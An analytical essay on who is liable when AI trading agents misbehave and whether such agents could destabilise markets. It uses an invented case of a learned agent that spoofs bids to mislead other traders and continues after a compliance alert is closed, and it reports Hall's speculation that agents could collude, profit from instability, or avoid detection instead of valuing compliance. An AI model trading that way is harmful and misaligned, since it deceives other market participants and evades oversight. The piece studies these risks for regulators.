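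The agent does this 400 times a day for 20 trading days and makes $40,000. Nobody at the firm or the vendor planned it. The firm had tested whether the agent was profitable and kept to its limits, but not whether it misled other traders. The surveillance system produces an alert on the evening of the eighth day. A compliance officer sees the pattern and closes the alert, because no trader meant to deceive anyone. By then the agent has made $16,000, and it makes another $24,000 after the alert is closed.

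### Six candidates

In the EU, RTS 6 keeps an investment firm fully responsible for its obligations when it buys or outsources trading software, and requires it to have enough knowledge and documentation to meet them. If the vendor keeps the training data secret and the firm can't learn enough by testing the software, the firm may be in breach before the agent has misled anyone. The UK version of RTS 6 has the same rule. In the US, FINRA tells broker-dealers that they remain responsible for functions they outsource. The CFTC requires registered firms to supervise their business diligently, but a firm that trades futures only for itself may not need to register.

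A senior manager's liability is narrower than the firm's. Under Britain's Senior Managers regime, the FCA can act against the manager responsible for an area in which the firm broke a rule, but it must show that the manager failed to take reasonable steps to prevent the breach. The nearest precedent is a 2023 case that did not involve trading, in which the PRA fined TSB bank's former chief information officer £81,620 for failing to take reasonable steps to oversee the supplier behind a botched computer migration. A manager who accepted a vendor's assurance that its policy "does not manipulate" would be in a similar position. A manager who had asked for conduct tests, read the results and followed up the alert would have a good defence, even if the firm had none.

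Individual developers face more risk in the US than elsewhere, at least on paper. Some must pass an examination and register with FINRA, which can fine or bar them. But punishing a developer for helping someone else manipulate a market generally requires proof that the developer knew about the manipulation. In 2019, US prosecutors dropped their case against Jitesh Thakkar, whose company had written software for the spoofer Navinder Sarao, after a jury failed to reach a verdict. An engineer who wrote an ordinary profit-based reward would be much harder to convict.

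The vendor usually owes its duties to the firm, under their contract. If the vendor promised that the policy was fit for its purpose or complied with market rules, the firm can sue if that promise is broken. Vendors commonly cap such claims. If the firm loses $2 million and the contract limits the vendor's liability to a year's fees of $200,000, the firm bears the other $1.8 million. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which covers products sold after 9 December 2026, makes suppliers strictly liable for defective software, but only for harm such as injury, damaged property and lost data, not for purely financial losses.

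Under MiFID II, the broker must vet clients that trade through its connection, monitor their orders and report suspected abuse. The American market access rule imposes its own checks. In this case, the broker could be liable for failing to detect 8,000 cancelled bids, but not for the manipulation itself unless it knowingly took part.

The firm here trades its own money, so no client is involved. When a manager trades for a client, the client normally bears ordinary trading losses and can recover them only by showing that the manager broke a duty or the contract, or misdescribed the system. A London case raised the question of whether a client could recover losses on such grounds.

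### Tyndaris v VWM: who set the stop-loss?

In 2017 Tyndaris, a Monaco investment manager, agreed to run an account for VWM, the investment company of the property tycoon Samathur Li Kin-kan. Simmons & Simmons' *AI-powered investments* (2019) explains that VWM wanted trading with no human intervention, to remove emotion and bias. K1, a supercomputer that analysed news and social media to predict market sentiment, was to make the decisions. Live trading began in December 2017, and VWM's notional investment peaked at $2.5 billion. VWM lost about $22 million, most of it on 14 February 2018, and demanded that trading stop.

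Tyndaris sued for about $3 million in unpaid fees. According to Bloomberg's *‘Captain Magic’ Clashes With Tycoon Over $5 Billion Hedge Fund*, VWM counterclaimed for $23 million, alleging that Tyndaris had exaggerated what K1 could do.

Much of the argument concerned a stop-loss, an automatic exit set at 1.4%. On 14 February, US inflation data moved the market against the trade and triggered it. The market recovered within hours. Financial Advisor's *Who to Take to Court When a Robot Loses Your Fortune* reports that Li claimed to have been told K1 would use deep learning to set the stop-loss each day. Raffaele Costa, who ran Tyndaris, denied this and said Li knew people would set it. Daniel Mattes, whose company had developed K1, said it was not designed to set stop-losses at all.

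If Mattes was right, a human made the decision that locked in the loss, whatever K1 had predicted. NZ Herald's *So who caused the loss of Li's lamented millions?* asks whether the developer should share the blame, and who was responsible for maintaining K1's code.

The High Court was due to hear the case in mid-2020 unless the parties settled. No judgment on liability appears to have followed, so they probably settled, and who bears such a loss remains an open question in English law. Simmons & Simmons expected that a manager might one day argue that an AI system's independent decision breaks the chain of causation, but doubted that a court would accept this in the short term. That doubt seems right, because a manager who promises to trade on a machine's signals can hardly treat a signal as an outside event.

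### Manipulation that nobody intended

The EU's Market Abuse Regulation and its British counterpart define manipulation partly by effect. Placing an order is manipulation if it gives, or is likely to give, a false or misleading signal about supply, demand or price, and the authority does not need to prove that anybody meant to mislead. The English Court of Appeal reached the same view on intent in 2010, under earlier British rules, in a case against the broker Winterflood. The person responsible has a defence if they can show both a legitimate reason and conformity with an accepted market practice, but regulators have formally accepted very few practices.

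The authority still has to prove that the signal was misleading, because honest market makers cancel most of their orders too. In the invented case, the timing shows that the agent's signal was misleading. The agent withdraws its bid just after selling, when a market maker has more reason to buy than before. The bid was also ten times the size of the position the agent was selling.

Criminal liability is narrower. The EU's directive on criminal sanctions requires member states to criminalise serious, intentional manipulation, and the main British offences also depend on what a person knew or intended.

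American law puts more weight on state of mind. The ban on spoofing in futures markets covers bids and offers made "with the intent to cancel" them before they trade, and the CFTC has said recklessness is not enough. The general antifraud rules for securities and futures also cover recklessness, which roughly means ignoring a danger so obvious that the person must have been aware of it. A company's state of mind normally comes from its employees, so someone at the firm must have had the required intent or recklessness.

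Under part of section 17(a) of the US Securities Act, the SEC needs to prove only negligence to act against a practice that deceives buyers of securities. The agent misled people into buying its 500 shares, so the provision might apply. It would be harder to use against an agent that spoofed in order to buy, because the people it deceived would be sellers.

The table assumes that the authority can prove the bids misleading, and that the agent trades in a market where the rule applies.

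| Rule | State of mind required | First eight days | Last twelve days |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU and UK market-abuse regulations, against the firm | None | Breach | Breach |
| US ban on spoofing in futures | Intent to cancel when placing the order | Probably no breach | Arguable |
| US general antifraud rules | Intent or recklessness | Breach only if the danger was obvious | Probably a breach |
| US section 17(a), sales of securities | Negligence | Breach if a careful firm would have tested conduct | Probably a breach |

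The alert makes little difference to whether the firm broke the European rules, though it would probably raise the fine. In the US, it may decide the case. A firm can't safely avoid such alerts by leaving surveillance off, because choosing not to know is itself evidence of recklessness.

FINRA also has a rule for its members that describes a pattern of disruptive quoting without mentioning intent. In this pattern, a trader places several orders on one side at different prices, trades on the other side, and then cancels the orders. This agent posts only one large bid at a time, so it might not fit the description.

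### Inferring intent from a program

Prosecutors can prove intent without a confession. The leading example is *USA v. Michael Coscia* (2017), in which the Seventh Circuit, the federal appeals court in Chicago, upheld a trader's conviction for spoofing and commodities fraud. For about ten weeks in 2011, Michael Coscia used two programs that placed a small order on one side of the market and much larger ones on the other. The small order traded at the price he wanted, and the programs cancelled the large ones. One round of selling copper futures and buying them back took about two-thirds of a second. Coscia made $1.4 million and received a three-year prison sentence.

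One of the two kinds of evidence came from the trading record. On the Chicago Mercantile Exchange, 35.61% of his small orders traded, but only 0.08% of his large ones. Of the large orders, 0.57% stayed in the market for more than a second, compared with 65% for other high-frequency traders.

The rest of the evidence concerned the programs' design. Jeremiah Park, who wrote them, testified that Coscia had asked for something that would act "like a decoy". The programs cancelled the large orders when a short time had passed, when one of them began to trade, or when the small order was complete. The court held that no single piece of evidence had to prove spoofing by itself, and that the evidence as a whole easily supported the verdict. It distinguished these orders from lawful ones that a trader cancels only if something happens later.

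A case against the learned agent would have the first kind of evidence but little of the second. No programmer like Park could describe an instruction, and no line of code would link the cancellation to the sale. But an investigator with the frozen network could recover similar evidence. Suppose the network cancels the large bid in 97% of simulated situations when the small sale goes through, but in only 10% when the sale fails and everything else is the same. That would show the bid's purpose about as clearly as Coscia's code did.

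It would not show that a person wanted this. To prove that, prosecutors would need evidence about the people who trained or ran the agent, such as a message in which an engineer noticed the cancelled bids and raised the size limit to get more of them. The *Coscia* judgment makes intent easier to prove, but somebody must still have had that intent.

### Whose knowledge counts when programs contract?

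The Singapore Court of Appeal considered a related problem in *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020), a contract case. In contract law, one side's knowledge of the other's mistake can undo a bargain. Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange and was also its main market maker. In April 2017, an oversight during a password change cut its quoting program off from outside prices, and the order book emptied.

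B2C2, another market maker, had programmed its software with a fallback for such cases, which was to offer ether at 10 bitcoin each, about 250 times the going rate. Quoine's system flagged two customers as running out of collateral and automatically bought ether for them at the best price available, which was B2C2's. In 13 trades, B2C2 received about 3,093 bitcoin for 309 ether worth roughly 12 bitcoin. Quoine cancelled the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued.

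Quoine argued that the trades were void because B2C2 had known they must be a mistake. But no person on either side knew about the trades when they happened, so the court looked at the programmer, B2C2 director Maxime Boonen. It asked whether he wrote the fallback price when he knew, or ought to have known, that only a mistaken buyer would accept it, and whether he was trying to exploit such a mistake. He was mainly protecting B2C2 against unexpected conditions, so the contracts stood and Quoine was liable for cancelling them.

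Both courts stressed that the programs were deterministic, meaning the same input always produced the same output. At trial, the Singapore International Commercial Court (2019) compared them to a kitchen blender and left open how the law would treat an AI that "could therefore be said to have a mind of its own". *Non-Deterministic Artificial Intelligence Systems and the Future of the Law* notes that each step of a deterministic program traces back to a programmer's decision. Society for Computers and Law's *Explainable machine learning* casts doubt on whether the programmer's knowledge is the right test for machine learning.

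This line should depend on whether a person selected the program's response, not on whether the program is deterministic. A frozen network that always takes its highest-ranked action is deterministic, yet no programmer chose its responses. Adding a random delay to B2C2's program would make it non-deterministic without making Boonen's thinking any less relevant.

Another part of the appeal judgment suits learned policies better. The court also counted what the programmer, or the person running the program, learned at any time before the contract formed. If they discovered a mistake and let the program continue in order to profit, that knowledge would count against them. By analogy, this points to the compliance officer's knowledge after the eighth day in the invented case, so it matters less which of the people who created the network, the reward and the training data counts as the "programmer".

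Even so, *Quoine* would do little to help the agent's victims. The majority thought the customers were mistaken about how the exchange would work, not about a term of the contract, and that this kind of mistake was not enough to undo the contract. Traders who paid an extra cent because of a false bid also knew the price and misjudged only the market conditions.

Jonathan Mance, dissenting, would have let Quoine undo the trades, partly because B2C2 recognised a fundamental mistake as soon as a person looked at them, and nobody else had yet relied on them. His approach doesn't depend on what the programmer was thinking when writing the program, so it would work equally well for a neural network.

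### Do opaque agents defeat the law?

The best-known argument that existing law will fail comes from the legal scholars Alessio Azzutti and Wolf-Georg Ringe and the computer scientist Siegfried Stiehl. *Machine Learning, Market Manipulation, and Collusion on Capital Markets* (Azzutti and Stiehl, 2021) summarises it. A self-learning agent can learn to manipulate markets or collude tacitly without being told to. If it is also a black box, its developers and users can't fully understand or predict what it does. Market-abuse law relies on traditional ideas of intent and causation, which assume that somebody chose the conduct and that a court can trace its results to that choice. The three scholars argue that these ideas may stop working when agents are autonomous and opaque.

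The law arguably has other tools. A firm that releases an agent without testing its conduct may be reckless, a firm that ignores an alert has failed to supervise, and RTS 6 imposes organisational duties regardless of intent. In Europe this argument is mostly convincing for spoofing, because the firm is liable for misleading orders even without proof of intent. Causation is also less of a problem than it looks, because showing that the firm's system posted a bid doesn't require knowing why the network posted it.

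US law leaves a gap in who answers for a learned trading decision. The SEC's statutory power to punish a failure to supervise applies when *another person* under supervision has broken the law. A trading agent is not a person, and if no employee had the required state of mind, there may be no such violation. FINRA's and the CFTC's supervision rules do not depend on someone else's violation, so they cover much of the gap, but only for the firms they bind. Breaching them results in a finding of poor supervision, which carries less stigma than a finding of manipulation.

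The scholars' argument is strongest for tacit collusion. Two agents that have learned to trade lightly may not mislead anyone. American and European competition law generally requires an agreement or some form of coordination between firms, and these agents have only watched prices. Closer supervision doesn't help if what they do is lawful.

*AI Trading and the Limits of the EU Enforcement Regime* questions whether European authorities can detect manipulation across fragmented markets well enough to deter it. A large enough fine can deter manipulation even when detection is rare, and EU law allows fines far above $40,000. But nobody at the invented firm weighed the gain against the fine, because nobody decided to manipulate. The threat of a fine can only give such a firm a reason to spend more on looking for misconduct.

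Recent cases have not tested any of this. In August 2025, the Seventh Circuit held in *United States v. Smith* that spoofing by three former JPMorgan traders was fraud. Quinn Emanuel's *The White Collar Appeal Seventh Circuit Holds Spoofing Is Fraud* adds that the decision leaves defendants almost no appeal if a trial judge declines to instruct the jury on good faith. That could matter to someone who honestly believed an agent was making markets. In another case, reported by Ruscoe (2025) in *Bogus AI Hedge Fund Chief Finalizes $4.1M SEC Deal*, a man pleaded guilty to scamming investors with false claims of AI-driven high-frequency trading.

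### What reforms would change

The easiest change would be to name an owner for each agent, as FMSB recommends. In the invented case, the alert would go to someone who had to decide whether the agent kept trading, and it would be clear later who knew. Naming an owner would do nothing about the first $16,000 unless the owner also had to approve conduct tests before release. Firms might appoint a junior person to take the blame, so the owner needs the authority to stop the agent.

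Mandatory decision logs would mainly help investigators. High-frequency traders in the EU already keep order records, but these don't include what the network observed or which version was running. The AI Act requires automatic logs only for high-risk systems, which don't include trading agents. A slow agent's logs would be fairly easy to store. An agent that decides every second from 1,000 four-byte inputs produces about 94 megabytes in a trading day of six and a half hours. With the logs and the saved weights, an investigator could rerun all 8,000 bids and see what triggered each cancellation, but the logs wouldn't have stopped the agent from making its $40,000.

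A negligence standard would matter most in the US. If negligence were enough to establish manipulation generally, the firm would probably be liable from the first day, since published research has shown that agents can learn to spoof and a simulator test is cheap. Courts would have to decide what a careful firm does, and could look to guidance such as ESMA's. A small firm that had followed that guidance and still missed the spoofing would not be liable.

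Strict liability would remove that defence. It would change little about fines in Europe, where the firm is already liable for the effect of its orders. It would make compensation claims easier to win, but hardly anybody would sue over a loss of about $5 on each of 8,000 sales, so a regulator would have to collect and distribute the money. Making the vendor strictly liable as well would give the company that knows most about the training a reason to test for misconduct, but it could be unfair when the customer has retrained the policy with a different reward.

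Licensing each agent before release is the most far-reaching option. MiFID II already requires high-frequency trading firms to be authorised, but supervisors do not approve each algorithm. An examiner with a good simulator might have found the false bids before anyone lost money. But the firm retrained the policy after buying it, so a licence for the vendor's version would not have covered the retrained one, and a firm that retrains every week would need 52 licences a year. *The Regulation of AI Trading from an AI Life Cycle Perspective*, by Azzutti, Ringe and Stiehl, considers regulation throughout an AI system's life, which suits retrained agents better than a single approval at the start.

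Euronews (2025) reports a more modest suggestion, that developers build circuit breakers into trading AI so that it stops before manipulation becomes a risk. A breaker that halted this agent after ten large bids, each cancelled just after a sale on the other side, would have stopped it on the first morning, after it had gained $50. The breaker would detect only patterns that someone had described in advance, but the firm could install it now, without a change in the law.

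## Can agents that obey their limits still destabilise a market together?

Regulators can hold every firm responsible for its own agent and still miss a danger that no single firm creates. A firm needs to know how much it would lose if prices fell, but a central bank also needs to know how much further prices would fall if many firms responded by selling. A firm's own risk model can't be used to estimate this because it usually treats market prices as given, even though the firms' combined sales help set them.

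### Ten agents with the same limit

Suppose ten agents at ten firms each hold $100 million of the same shares. Each has a one-day 99% VaR limit of $2.33 million. Daily volatility is 1%, which puts all ten exactly at the limit. They estimate volatility with a common formula:

new variance = 0.94 × old variance + 0.06 × (latest daily return)²

The market is thin, so every $100 million of sales lowers the price by 2%. Then bad news lowers the price by 4%. The volatility estimate rises to 1.38%, and the VaR limit now allows a position of only $72.5 million. Each agent now holds shares worth $96 million, so it has to sell $23.5 million. Those sales lower the price again, which raises the volatility estimate and forces more sales.

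| | Volatility estimate | Largest position allowed | Each agent sells | Resulting price fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After the news | 1.38% | $72.5 million | $23.5 million | 4.7% |
| One day later | 1.76% | $56.7 million | $12.4 million | 2.5% |
| Two days later | 1.81% | $55.1 million | $0.2 million | 0.04% |

The selling then stops, with the price 10.8% below where it started. If only one of the ten firms had this limit and the others kept their shares, its sales would lower the price by about 0.5%. The total fall would be 4.5%, and there would be no second round.

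All ten agents did what their firms wanted. RTS 6 requires a firm to test that its algorithm doesn't contribute to disorderly trading, but a firm that tests its agent alone would see only the harmless 0.5% and approve the agent.

Spare room under the limit makes the total fall much smaller. If five of the ten agents had held only $50 million, they would not have needed to sell, and the total fall would have been 6.4%. A slower volatility estimate also reduces the fall. With a weight of 0.03 on the latest return instead of 0.06, the ten original agents would have caused a total fall of 6.9%. But each firm would then have kept larger positions for longer in a falling market, and its risk managers might reasonably dislike that.

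The form of the limit also matters. An investment fund whose VaR may not exceed 200% of a reference portfolio's VaR can often keep its positions when the whole market becomes more volatile, because the reference portfolio's VaR rises as well. A fund whose VaR may not exceed 20% of its net assets may have to sell.

Agents following written rules would produce the same spiral, so learning isn't required. Learning could make the spiral worse, because an agent trained to maximise profit under a limit often has reason to use the whole limit. It could also help, because an agent trained alongside other forced sellers might learn to stay below its limit, though one trained alone would have no reason to.

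### Val, Flo and the manager

In May 2024, Jonathan Hall gave the fullest early statement of this worry by an official. He was an external member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, which monitors risks to the British financial system. In *Monsters in the deep?*, Hall (2024) considered what would happen if neural networks came to choose and carry out trading strategies. He called such systems deep trading agents and imagined two of them.

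The first, Val, looks for assets whose prices differ from their fair value. If Val does this better than people, investors move their money to Val and its imitators, and human traders leave the market. Prices become more accurate in normal times. But as more money follows one strategy, its profits shrink, and traders have to borrow more to maintain their returns. Hall compared this to Long-Term Capital Management, the hedge fund that nearly collapsed in 1998 after many others copied its methods.

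Hall's concern about brittleness comes from image recognition, where a change too small for a person to notice can make a neural network classify a panda as a gibbon with high confidence. A tiny change in prices might similarly switch a trading network's output from "buy" to "strong sell", and staff would struggle to tell whether the new output was an error or reflected a real pattern in the market.

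The second agent, Flo, predicts what other traders will do. Flo might learn to collude, as agents have in simulations, or learn that unstable markets are the most profitable. It would then have an incentive to make a shock worse, and that incentive might not show on an ordinary day. Hall therefore wanted stress tests to search for such incentives as well as for losses.

Hall insisted that a manager who chooses a complex network over a simpler model is responsible for whatever the network does differently, even if a simplified explanation of it had looked reassuring. He also suggested training agents to respect regulators' rule books and checking that they value compliance itself, not just avoiding detection.

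Hall acknowledged that some of this is speculative. He called the analysis a thought experiment about future systems and offered his view that neural networks would make trading more correlated as an intuition. Networks with different data and time horizons might keep the market diverse. He wanted tight stop-loss limits on each agent, but also warned that similar stop-loss rules can cause self-reinforcing waves of selling, as in past flash crashes. The ten-agent example suggests that both points are right, and that supervisors should care how many firms set their limits at the same level.

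*BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk* (Commons) reported that Hall told a parliamentary committee in October 2025 that the Bank saw no systemic risk from AI in financial markets at that time, though herding might become one. *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress* (Jakubowski, 2026) reported that Hall warned in November 2026 that autonomous agents could collude, amplify volatility and threaten the supply of liquidity. The two statements are compatible because the first describes risk at the time and the second describes what could happen.

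### Simulations and a market-wide kill switch

A parliamentary committee criticised the Bank of England for a "wait-and-see" approach to AI. Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says it Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026) reports that the Bank rejected the criticism in April, saying it was already running scenario analysis and simulations, including tests for herding.

Sarah Breeden, the Bank's deputy governor for financial stability, went further in June at the European Central Bank's annual forum in Portugal. *Agents of change* (Breeden, 2026) warned central banks to prepare for more surprises from AI. Berchem's *Keeping an eye on AI in financial services* quotes the main passage on regulation: "Our frameworks were not built to contemplate autonomous agents". Breeden added that it was probably unrealistic to have a person check everything an agent does, although many firms'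 controls now rely on human supervision.

Computer Weekly's *Bank of England explores trading ‘kill switches’ to contain AI meltdowns* reports that the Bank is working with Germany's Bundesbank and the BIS Innovation Hub, the technology arm of the Bank for International Settlements, on simulations meant to show which features of an agent's design cause herding. Breeden said the simulations could also test remedies, such as adding public policy objectives to what agents maximise, or introducing a switch to limit or stop trading across the market if faulty AI models caused a meltdown.

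The kill switch that RTS 6 requires stops one firm's orders. The nearest existing equivalent to a market-wide switch is a circuit breaker. For example, US share trading pauses for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7% below the previous day's close, except late in the day. In the ten-agent example, no day's fall reaches 5%, so a breaker set at 7% would never trigger.

Halting trading at a lower threshold would give buyers time to arrive, which could stop the selling spiral. But a pause doesn't bring the agents back within their limits, so they would still have to sell when trading resumed. Some might also learn to sell early whenever a halt looked likely.

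Stopping only the AI agents would raise other problems. Some of them might be buying, or quoting prices that other traders needed, and stopping a bank's hedging agent would leave the bank's options unhedged. It would also be hard to decide when to use a switch designed for faulty models, because none of the ten agents is faulty. Temporarily relaxing the limits might work better, though each firm would then carry more risk while the market was unstable.

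### What the Bank's two reports say

The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (July 2026) says that trading firms currently use more autonomous AI mainly for research, coding, surveillance and other lower-risk tasks. Firms find it hard to anticipate these systems' outputs and to validate them in markets where economic relationships can change quickly. The Bank expects firms to become less cautious if AI begins to beat traditional models in tests. They might then rely on it directly for trading decisions, which could make their behaviour more correlated. The Bank asks whether regulators would have the information and powers to detect and contain this.

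The same report describes Project Logos, a joint project with the BIS Innovation Hub in which language-model agents act as portfolio managers in a simulated market. The simulation should help answer questions about herding, but its results may not carry over to narrow RL policies. It would also need realistic risk limits to reproduce the spiral in the example, because those limits force the agents to sell.

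The summary of the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (November 2026) has a more worried tone. It says that recent incidents have shown how hard it is to control both individual agents and groups of them, but the conclusions it draws from this are mainly about cyber and operational risk, not trading.

Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026) explains that the November report covers trading agents in more detail elsewhere. The committee considered how agents at different institutions might respond to similar information, and concluded that they could cause harm even if each worked as intended. It judged that the use of agents in systemically important functions was still limited. In a survey that the Bank and the FCA published in October, 46% of respondents had agents that could act within set restrictions, 22% had agents with conditional autonomy, and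 only 2% had agents with broad autonomy. These figures cover financial services generally, so they give little indication of how much trading such agents control.

### Do AI traders herd more than people?

The best-known experiment suggests that language models herd less than people. In *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, Hansen and Lee (2025), who both work in the Federal Reserve System, repeated a 2009 study of 32 finance professionals in London, using language models instead of people. They define herding narrowly, as ignoring one's own information to follow the crowd.

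In the experiment, an asset starts at a price of 50 and will turn out to be worth either 0 or 100. Each trader gets a private signal that is right 70% of the time and can also see earlier trades. Before learning the signal, each trader states what they would do if it is good and what they would do if it is bad. The computer then picks one trader to act, and a market maker adjusts the price.

In the first version, the market maker knows there is news about the asset, so the price fully reflects past trades and traders should always follow their signals. In the second, the market maker thinks news is unlikely and moves the price too little. After several purchases, the asset may be worth buying even for a trader with a bad signal, so herding can be profitable.

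Hansen and Lee (2026), a revised version of the paper, gives results averaged over four models: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Llama 3 and Nova Pro. For the human group, the split between trading with and against the crowd is partly an estimate.

| Share of decisions | People, first version | Models, first version | People, second version | Models, second version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Followed the signal, good or bad | 45.7% | 61.0% | 50.9% | 97.4% |
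| Made the same trade whatever the signal | 19.0% | 9.4% | 12.0% | 0% |
| – with the crowd (herding) | 4.9% | 0% | 6.2% | 0% |
| – against the crowd | 8.9% | 9.4% | 2.4% | 0% |

The models never herded in either version. Hansen and Lee conclude that AI trading could lead to fewer price bubbles, but the models' written reasons suggest that they avoided herding by overlooking useful evidence. In one round of the second version, the price was about 62 after four purchases and one sale. Claude 3.7 reasoned that a bad signal made the asset worth 30, so it should sell. It overlooked the evidence from the earlier trades, which put the asset's average value at 83 even with a bad signal.

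A better trader would not make that mistake. When Hansen and Lee told the models when herding was profitable, they herded in 47% of decisions, and their average payoff in the second version rose from 3.80 to 14.95. Because the models were told this, the result doesn't show that they could have worked it out themselves, but an RL agent trained on profit would have a strong incentive to learn it. Herding of this kind can move prices towards their true value sooner, but it can also push them past it.

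The models were also less logical than the main results suggest. When green meant good news and red meant bad news, they followed their signals 98.5% of the time. With the colours reversed, this fell to 50.8%, and in a quarter of decisions they bought on bad news or sold on good news. All four models are old as of December 2026, so newer ones may behave differently.

A more basic limitation for questions about financial stability is that the experiment gives each trader a separate signal. If the asset will be worth 100, the chance that ten traders all get the same signal is about 2.8%. But ten agents that interpret the same news report in the same way all get the same signal. If they always follow it, all ten make the same trades, without any herding as Hansen and Lee define it. They call this danger model monoculture and leave it outside their study. They also cite del Rio-Chanona and colleagues,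 who found that language models' answers vary less than people's, which makes monoculture more plausible.

### Are today's agents too constrained to matter?

Sceptics have good evidence that agents are unlikely to destabilise a large market together at present. FMSB's members say that no AI model in their markets trades with full autonomy, and the Bank's July report is broadly consistent with this. According to Seers (2026), Breeden cited a Cambridge survey finding that 52% of finance firms already use agentic AI, but said that in trading they mostly use it for lower-risk tasks. A few supervised agents with small positions are unlikely to move a large market.

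That argument depends on the number and size of the agents, and it is stronger than the argument that their constraints make them safe. The ten agents in the example had to sell because they were tightly constrained. A human risk manager might have allowed a temporary breach, but might equally have ordered the same sale.

Firms already sell together without advanced AI agents. According to the Bank's November report, hedge funds with similar strategies rely relatively heavily on borrowed money in many government bond markets, and funds cutting their positions seem to have contributed to a rise in French bond yields. The effects on other markets were limited, which gives the sceptics some support, but it is still unclear whether learned policies would make such episodes larger or more frequent.

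A stressed market would be the best test. Supervisors could use firms' order records to compare learned agents with human traders and written programs that had similar positions and limits. If the learned agents at unconnected firms sold much more closely together than the others did, and prices fell further as a result, the sceptical view would be hard to defend. If many of the learned agents bought while others sold, that view would look much stronger.

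Supervisors probably couldn't run this comparison easily today. RTS 6 requires firms to be able to trace each order to an algorithm, but supervisors would also need to know which algorithms are learned and which share a model, a data supplier or a way of estimating volatility. One episode could be a coincidence, so they would need to start collecting that information well before the agents became large enough to affect the market.
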